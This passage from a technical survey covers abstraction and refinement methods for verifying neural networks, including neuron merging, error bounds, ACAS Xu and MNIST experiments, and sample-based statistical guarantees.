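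The loop can preserve its progress by keeping earlier results. Each abstract network gives a valid lower bound on the original network's margin between the correct label and each rival label, so the loop can keep the highest bound found for each rival. If the verifier splits the query region into parts, it does not need to prove the same part twice.

The recursion can also rank the neurons, which would put the suggestion of Ashok and colleagues into practice. Let $g_s$ be the most that one unit of error in neuron $s$ of the next layer can add to the output error, computed by multiplying the absolute merged weights backward from the output. Neuron $i$ then contributes

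$$e_i \sum_s g_s\, |w_{s,i}|$$

to the output error bound. One backward pass gives this number for every removed neuron, so it takes much less computation than look-ahead. It also includes the outgoing weights, which the difference-guided rule omits, and it covers the whole query region instead of one input. The neuron with the largest contribution is still only a good candidate, because of the effect in the last example.

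### Merging so that the output can only grow

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz built a complete refinement loop that needs neither deviations nor a sample set. Their merging never lowers the output, so it suits properties of the form "the output never exceeds $c$".

Before merging, the method replaces each hidden neuron with copies that each affect the output in only one direction, because a single neuron can raise some neurons in the next layer and lower others. The copies have the same incoming weights as the original and divide its outgoing weights among them. One division separates positive from negative weights. The other, made layer by layer from the output backward, separates connections to neurons that raise the output from connections to neurons that lower it. Each neuron becomes at most four copies, and the network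 still computes exactly the same function.

Two neurons can merge if they belong to the same layer and the same one of the four types. Take three neurons that raise the output and have positive outgoing weights. They read $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the weights

$$(1, -2), \qquad (4, -1), \qquad (2, -3) .$$

The merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight for each input, $(4, -1)$, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the three original outgoing weights. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as each of the three original values. On the input $(1, 0)$, the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. When the neurons being merged lower the network's output, the merged neuron takes the smallest incoming weights instead.

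If $(1, 0)$ is a spurious counterexample, the loop has to separate one of the three neurons from the group. For each neuron, it multiplies the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value on the counterexample and takes the largest product. The first neuron scores $|1-4| \cdot |1-4| = 9$, the second scores 0, and the third scores $|2-4| \cdot |2-4| = 4$. The loop separates the first neuron and leaves the other two merged. If this split doesn't remove the counterexample, the loop repeats the step.

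Unlike restoration under the error recursion, a split here can never loosen the bound. If $\bar N$ is the abstract network before the split and $\bar N'$ the one after it, then

$$N(x) \le \bar N'(x) \le \bar N(x)$$

for every input $x$. Merging the separated neuron back into its group would turn $\bar N'$ into $\bar N$, and merging never lowers the output.

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* reuses work from earlier rounds. Whatever the verifier has ruled out for a coarse network is also impossible in its refinement, so the verifier can store this information and skip the corresponding case splits in later runs.

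A classifier has several outputs, so the user adds neurons to compare them. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2 - y_1)$ is positive exactly when label 2 beats label 1. Further neurons can combine several such conditions into one output. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz consider the added neurons negligible, but Ashok and colleagues object that the approach grows exponentially with the number of outputs.

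### How much the loop saved on ACAS Xu

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested the loop on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each and up to 1,200 after the copying step. They used the exact verifier Marabou, with a limit of 20 hours per query, and compared the loop with Marabou alone.

| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with the loop | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with the loop |
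|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 collision-avoidance queries | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

On the collision-avoidance queries that both methods solved, the loop reduced the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. It also solved 23 more queries overall. On the robustness queries that both methods solved, its median time was hundreds of times shorter, but it failed on 88 others that Marabou solved directly. Most robustness queries were easy for the loop, but a minority needed so much refinement that it ran out of time. Running the loop with a short time limit and then switching to the original network would probably avoid most of these failures.

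Network size did not fully predict these results. On the collision-avoidance queries, the abstract networks that gave the final answer were much faster to verify than the original networks, even though they had more neurons (385 on average, compared with 310 in the originals, counting inputs and outputs). On the robustness queries, the final abstract networks had only about 104 neurons.

The amount of merging done before the first verification query also affected the running time. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tried merging until each hidden layer had at most four neurons, and also a more careful method that stopped merging as soon as the property failed on one of a finite set of chosen inputs. Merging down to four neurons was almost always faster, perhaps because Marabou answers queries about very coarse networks quickly. They had expected the careful method to be faster because it should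 need less refinement. A poor choice of inputs would have affected the running time but not the soundness, because the inputs only decide when to stop merging.

### Refinement in the search for explanations

A refinement loop can save more when it answers many related queries. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses one to explain why a network gave an image its label. The method looks for a sufficient set of pixels, meaning that the label stays the same if these pixels keep their values and all the others vary within a given radius. The set is minimal if removing any one pixel would make it insufficient.

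The standard algorithm starts with all pixels in the set and goes through them one at a time. It removes a pixel whenever a verifier proves that the remaining set is still sufficient. An MNIST image therefore needs 784 queries.

Bassan and colleagues first answer each query on an abstract network. They build it with Ladner and Althoff's interval method, so its output is a range. If the range proves that the label cannot change, they remove the pixel from the set. Otherwise, they run a counterexample on the original network. If that network's label also changes, the pixel stays. If it doesn't, they refine the abstract network and try again.

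Their toy example has three inputs and three hidden neurons, and the original network gives label 2 as long as the third input stays fixed. With all three hidden neurons merged, the output ranges are $[4, 28]$ for label 1 and $[17, 59]$ for label 2. These ranges overlap, so the abstract network can't prove that the label stays 2. After refinement, only the first two neurons are merged and the ranges are $[8, 22]$ and $[37, 55]$, which proves that fixing the third input alone is sufficient for label 2. The example simplifies the merging step, but it shows that a partial refinement can answer a query without restoring the whole network.

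Once a pixel leaves the set, it can vary in every later query, so the queries get harder as the search continues. The loop therefore starts each query at the network size that worked for the previous one, which avoids repeating attempts at smaller sizes that would probably fail.

Bassan and colleagues compared the loop with the standard algorithm on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, using CORA as the verifier for both methods. The set sizes in the table are averages after a fixed time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

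| Dataset | Average time, original network | Average time, with the loop | Time saved | Pixels left, original network | Pixels left, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 502 | 231 |

Both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end, and most pixels were settled on the smaller networks. These savings account for the failed attempts, unlike savings calculated from the final network alone.

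Refinement helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the best network of fixed size kept 50% of the neurons and left 286 pixels at the time limit, compared with 204 for the refinement loop. On CIFAR-10, a fixed network with 90% of the neurons left 311 pixels, compared with the loop's 308. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 seems to come from removing a few neurons that barely affect the bounds, which requires no refinement.

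## How much does the result depend on the sample inputs?

The sample inputs determine which neurons the algorithm merges and, in the original theorems, how large an error the bound allows for. If the samples lead to a poor choice of neurons, the abstract network differs more from the original than necessary, and a sound method fails to prove some properties that hold. If the samples miss a large deviation and the error bound relies on them, the method can certify a false property, as it did for the two-neuron network. The corrected recursion takes its deviations from a proof about the query region, so the samples can reduce its precision but can't make it certify a false property.

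### Deviations on new images

Chau and colleagues measured how well sampled deviations predict the deviations on new images. For each removed neuron, they divide its deviation on a test image $x$ by its largest deviation on the training samples $x_s$:

$$\frac{\big|z_i(x) - \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} z_j(x)\big|}{\max_s \big|z_i(x_s) - \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} z_j(x_s)\big|} .$$

A ratio above 1 means the test image produced a larger deviation than any sample did, so the $\epsilon$ in LiNNA's theorem doesn't cover that image. This happened for some neurons of the 3×100 MNIST network with 30% of its neurons removed, although the geometric mean of the ratio over 100 test images was very small.

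The geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of $N$ numbers, hides large values. If the ratio is 0.01 on nine images and 1.5 on a tenth, the geometric mean is about 0.0165 and the ordinary average is 0.16, but a proof depends on the largest ratio, 1.5.

Some ratios above 1 would occur even if the samples represented new images perfectly. If $n$ samples and $m$ test images come independently from the same source, the image with the largest deviation is equally likely to be any of the $n + m$, so it is a test image with probability $m/(n+m)$. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 test images, this is about 9%, so about eight of the 90 removed neurons would have a ratio above 1. The true number is probably higher, because LiNNA fits its coefficients to the samples, which makes the deviations smaller on the samples than on other images.

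Chau and colleagues repeated the measurement for reduction rates up to 90%. The geometric mean stayed below 0.3 in all but one case, while the largest ratio rose steadily. They suggest that a smaller abstraction may fail on only slightly more inputs, but by a wider margin. The ratios were most stable in the first hidden layer and least stable in the last.

These ratios measure how well the samples predict a deviation, not its size. If the largest sampled deviation were 0.1 in a network reduced by 30% and 2 in one reduced by 90%, a ratio of 0.3 would mean a deviation of 0.03 in the first network and 0.6 in the second.

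### Comparing weights instead of activations

A method that compares weights needs no samples. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, defines when two neurons are similar enough to merge by a condition called δ-bisimulation. It divides every layer into groups, and two neurons may share a group if they meet three requirements:

- They have the same activation function.
- Their biases differ by at most $\delta$.
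- For every group in the previous layer, the sums of their incoming weights from that group differ by at most $\delta$.

Only the sums of the weights matter because the neurons in a group output nearly the same value. Suppose two neurons in one group both output $v$. A neuron that reads them with weights 1 and 3 receives $4v$, and so does a neuron that reads them with weights 2 and 2. With $\delta = 0$, this merge leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, and Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network this kind of merging can produce. For $\delta > 0$, there may be no unique best grouping. With $\delta = 0.2$, a neuron with weight 1.0 can share a group with a neuron of weight 0.8 or one of weight 1.2, but not with both.

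Prabhakar reports no experiments, so Chau and colleagues wrote their own implementation of δ-bisimulation to compare with LiNNA. Their implementation merges two neurons only if each pair of corresponding weights differs by at most $\delta$, so it would not merge the neurons with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$. The results are therefore for a simpler variant of δ-bisimulation.

LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons from MNIST networks with four hidden layers of at least 400 neurons each without a significant loss of accuracy, while bisimulation could remove only 55%. For a 4×400 network, this leaves 320 neurons with LiNNA and 720 with bisimulation. LiNNA could remove 60% of the neurons from a 3×100 FashionMNIST network, but with bisimulation, accuracy fell rapidly once 40% were removed. Bisimulation's results also varied more across networks and were slightly worse on deeper ones.

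LiNNA replaces neurons by weighted sums, so these comparisons mix the effect of the sums with the effect of using activations. Chau and colleagues separated the two by also running LiNNA on weights. This version kept less accuracy than LiNNA with activations, and it beat bisimulation only at high reduction rates. Much of LiNNA's advantage therefore seems to come from the activations. For example, a weight on a pixel that is black in every image doesn't affect the activations on those images, but a method that uses only weights has to treat it like any other weight.

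For a proof, this blindness to the data is useful, because the pixel may vary in the query region. Prabhakar bounds the output error for any input $x$, with no sample set, by

$$b\,\frac{(2a)^k - 1}{2a - 1}, \qquad a = \lambda\, n\, w, \qquad b = \lambda\,(m K \lVert x \rVert + 1)\,\delta .$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers after the input, $\lambda$ is 1 for ReLU, $n$ is the largest number of neurons in any layer, and $m$ is the largest number of groups in any layer. The largest single weight is $w$, the largest input value is $\lVert x \rVert$, and $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The printed theorem has $(2/a)^k$, which Chau and colleagues also take to be a misprint.

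The bound is far too large to use. For example, a 3×100 MNIST network has 784 input neurons, so if its largest weight is 0.5, then $a = 392$. Even with $\delta = 0.001$ and the generous assumption that $K = 1$, the bound on the output error is about 380 million.

The error bound can also be too small. The proof assumes that no activation exceeds $K \lVert x \rVert$, but biases can make this false. Suppose the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 100)$ feeds two neurons with weights 1.0 and 1.1, and the output is their sum. Merging them requires $\delta = 0.1$. At $x = 0$, the original network outputs $100 + 110 = 210$ and the merged network can output 200, an error of 10, but the formula limits the error to about 2.5. Adding the largest activation at input zero to $K \lVert x \rVert$ would fix this.

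Similar weights help more in the corrected recursion, where they bound each deviation directly. If two neurons in the first hidden layer have equal biases and their weights differ by at most 0.001 on each of the 784 pixels, their outputs differ by at most 0.784 on every image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

### Bounds from tropical geometry

Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026), in *TropNNC*, present a newer method that also needs only the weights. It uses tropical geometry, which studies functions built from maxima and sums, including those that ReLU networks compute. The method clusters neurons by their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Fotopoulos and colleagues report that it is competitive with ThiNet, a pruning method that does use data, on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. TropNNC's success may come partly from including the outgoing weights, as the clustering by weights that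 Kuniya and Ohkubo tested did and the bisimulation experiments did not.

The clearest bound is for a network with one hidden layer and one output, $v(x) = \sum_i c_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x + b_i)$. The method describes neuron $i$ by the vector $g_i = |c_i|\,(a_i, b_i)$ and clusters neurons with positive and negative outgoing weights separately. It replaces each cluster by one neuron whose vector is the sum of the cluster's vectors. If $d$ is the largest distance from any $g_i$ to its cluster's center, the new output $\tilde v$ satisfies

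$$\max_{\lVert x \rVert \le r} |v(x) - \tilde v(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{r^2 + 1}\, \sum_i \min(\lVert g_i \rVert,\, d) .$$

A short calculation without tropical geometry shows why the error is small when the vectors are close. Let $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ be the inputs to the ReLUs of a cluster, scaled by the outgoing weights, and let $\mu$ be their average. The merged neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(n\mu) = n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu)$, so

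$$\Big| \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i h_i\Big) \Big| = \Big| \sum_i \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu)\big) \Big| \le \sum_i |h_i - \mu| .$$

Each gap $|h_i - \mu|$ is at most the distance from $g_i$ to the center, multiplied by $\sqrt{r^2+1}$, the greatest possible length of the vector $(x, 1)$.

In the three-neuron network $y = 2z_1 - z_2 - z_3$ from the discussion of refinement, the method never merges $z_1$ with the others, because its outgoing weight has the opposite sign. This prevents the cancellation that made DeepAbstract's lifting fail. The method merges $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and $z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-2)$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x-3)$. The error is largest at $x = 0.6$, where $z_2 + z_3 = 0.2$ and the merged neuron outputs 0. The short calculation bounds the error on the box $[0.5, 1.5]$ by 0.5, and the published bound with $r = 1.5$ gives about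 3.8. Both bounds hold without any samples.

The published bound is loose partly because it covers a ball of inputs around zero instead of a small region around an image. The ball's radius $r$ must be $\sqrt{784} = 28$ to include every possible MNIST image, however small the query region is. A user could center the ball on an image $x_0$ by replacing each bias $b_i$ with $b_i + a_i \cdot x_0$, which describes the same network in terms of the change from $x_0$. For a box of radius 0.01, $r$ is then 0.28 and the factor in front of the sum falls from 28 to 1.04, though the distances between the vectors also change.

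The guarantees are weaker for realistic networks. For networks with several outputs, the theorem covers a variant of the algorithm and counts the whole contribution of some neurons as error. Fotopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that these "null" neurons are too common in practice to neglect. For deep networks, their theorem assumes compact clusters and training with enough weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. It also contains an unspecified constant, raised to a higher power for each later layer. They argue that the theorem's worst case is very unlikely, but a verifier can't calculate a numerical bound from the theorem without a value for the constant.

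### What fresh samples can guarantee

Samples cannot bound the largest deviation, but they can bound how often a deviation exceeds a given value. Draw $n$ new inputs independently from the distribution that the network will meet, and let $M$ be the largest deviation on them. Suppose that more than a share $p$ of the distribution has a deviation above $M$. Then all $n$ inputs have missed the $p$ largest deviations, which happens with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. To be 99% confident, we set this probability to 0.01 and solve for $p$:

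$$p = 1 - 0.01^{1/n} \approx \frac{4.6}{n} .$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, this means that with 99% confidence, at most 0.46% of inputs from the distribution have a deviation larger than the largest one measured. The bound is 4.5% with 100 inputs and 0.046% with 10,000, and reaching 0.01% takes about 46,000. These bounds do not depend on the size of the network or the shape of the distribution.

The guarantee also depends on what the user measures. If they record a separate maximum for each of 90 removed neurons, the shares of inputs that may exceed these maxima can add up to 41%, and the confidence falls too. It is better to run both networks on each new input and record only the largest error on any output. Let $\varepsilon$ be the maximum of these errors over all the new inputs. Then, for at least 99.54% of inputs, a label that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ in the abstract network is also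 the original network's label.

The guarantee holds only if the inputs used to measure the error weren't used to build either network. LiNNA's coefficients, for example, can fit a small sample set perfectly and still be wrong on other inputs. Images used to train the original network can't be used to measure the error either, because the network may behave differently on them than on new ones. Ashok and colleagues used 54,000 MNIST images for training and 6,000 to decide when to stop, and they judged the size of the abstraction by its test accuracy. A user following this approach could reserve half of the 10,000 test images for measuring the error, which would give a share of about 0.09%.

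The inputs must also come from the distribution the network will be used on. If some inputs become up to ten times as likely as before, the 0.46% can grow to 4.6%. If new kinds of input appear, such as photographs from a different camera, the calculation gives no limit.

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the distribution. The slightly altered images in a robustness query are so rare among natural images that all of them could lie within the 0.46%. The guarantee can therefore support a claim about average reliability but can't establish local robustness.

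Drawing the samples from the query region doesn't solve this problem, because random points rarely come close to the worst one. For example, two active neurons in the first hidden layer might agree on the central image but have weights that differ by the same amount $v$ on all 784 pixels, with varying signs. In a box of radius $\delta$, their deviation reaches $784\,v\delta$ at a corner. At a random point, the contributions of the pixels mostly cancel, so the deviation is typically about $16\,v\delta$. The largest deviation among 1,000 random points would be around $55\,v\delta$, or 7% of the true maximum. Almost all of the box does have a smaller deviation than the sampled maximum, but an attacker would choose the corner. For two active neurons, the exact formula for the first hidden layer gives the deviation at that corner with a single sum over the pixels.

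### Choosing the samples

When samples are used only to choose which neurons to merge, the user can pick whichever samples give the tightest bounds. Samples usually come from the training data. Chau and colleagues conclude that sample sets can be quite small, which keeps the method fast, but they give no rule for the size. For LiNNA, the set should be much larger than the number of neurons kept in a layer, or the coefficients may not hold for other inputs.

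Using sample inputs from inside the query region could give better merges for that query, because neurons that differ on the data as a whole may behave alike around one image. But the user would have to cluster again for every image. In the lifting experiment on the 6×300 network, clustering and merging took 13 seconds, while DeepPoly ran only about four seconds faster per image on the smaller network. Even LiNNA's variance heuristic, which takes a few seconds, could take nearly as long as it saves.

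Rare classes are a problem for any sample set that follows the natural frequencies. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 samples belong to a rare class, and that one neuron outputs 3 on these samples and 0 on all others. Its distance from a neuron that always outputs 0 is

$$\sqrt{10 \cdot 3^2} \approx 9.5 .$$

Over 10,000 samples, two neurons that differ by only 0.1 on every sample are $\sqrt{10{,}000 \cdot 0.1^2} = 10$ apart. K-means would therefore sooner merge the rare-class neuron with the inactive one than merge these two. If it kept the inactive neuron, the network could lose its ability to recognize the rare class. The variance heuristic would also remove the rare-class neuron early, since its output hardly varies over the sample set.

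Test accuracy would barely reveal the loss, because getting every image of the rare class wrong lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the one point that Ashok and colleagues allowed. The statistical guarantee would not reveal the loss either, since the whole class fits into the 0.46%. A simple remedy is to take the same number of samples from each class. With 1,000 samples from the rare class among the 10,000, the distance from the inactive neuron rises to about 95. For a guarantee about that class, the user would have to draw 1,000 fresh images from it alone.

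Ashok and colleagues left out the ACAS Xu networks partly because suitable data is hard to get. This obstacle may be surmountable, because these networks have only five inputs, each with a known range. A grid with ten values per input has 100,000 points and could serve as the sample set, while a grid this fine for a 784-pixel image would have $10^{784}$ points. The grid would include situations that aircraft rarely meet, but a property that must hold over a whole region covers those situations too. The other reasons for leaving out these networks would remain. They are too compact to show much benefit from merging and cannot be scaled up, and the properties that researchers usually verify on them are hard to express in DeepPoly.
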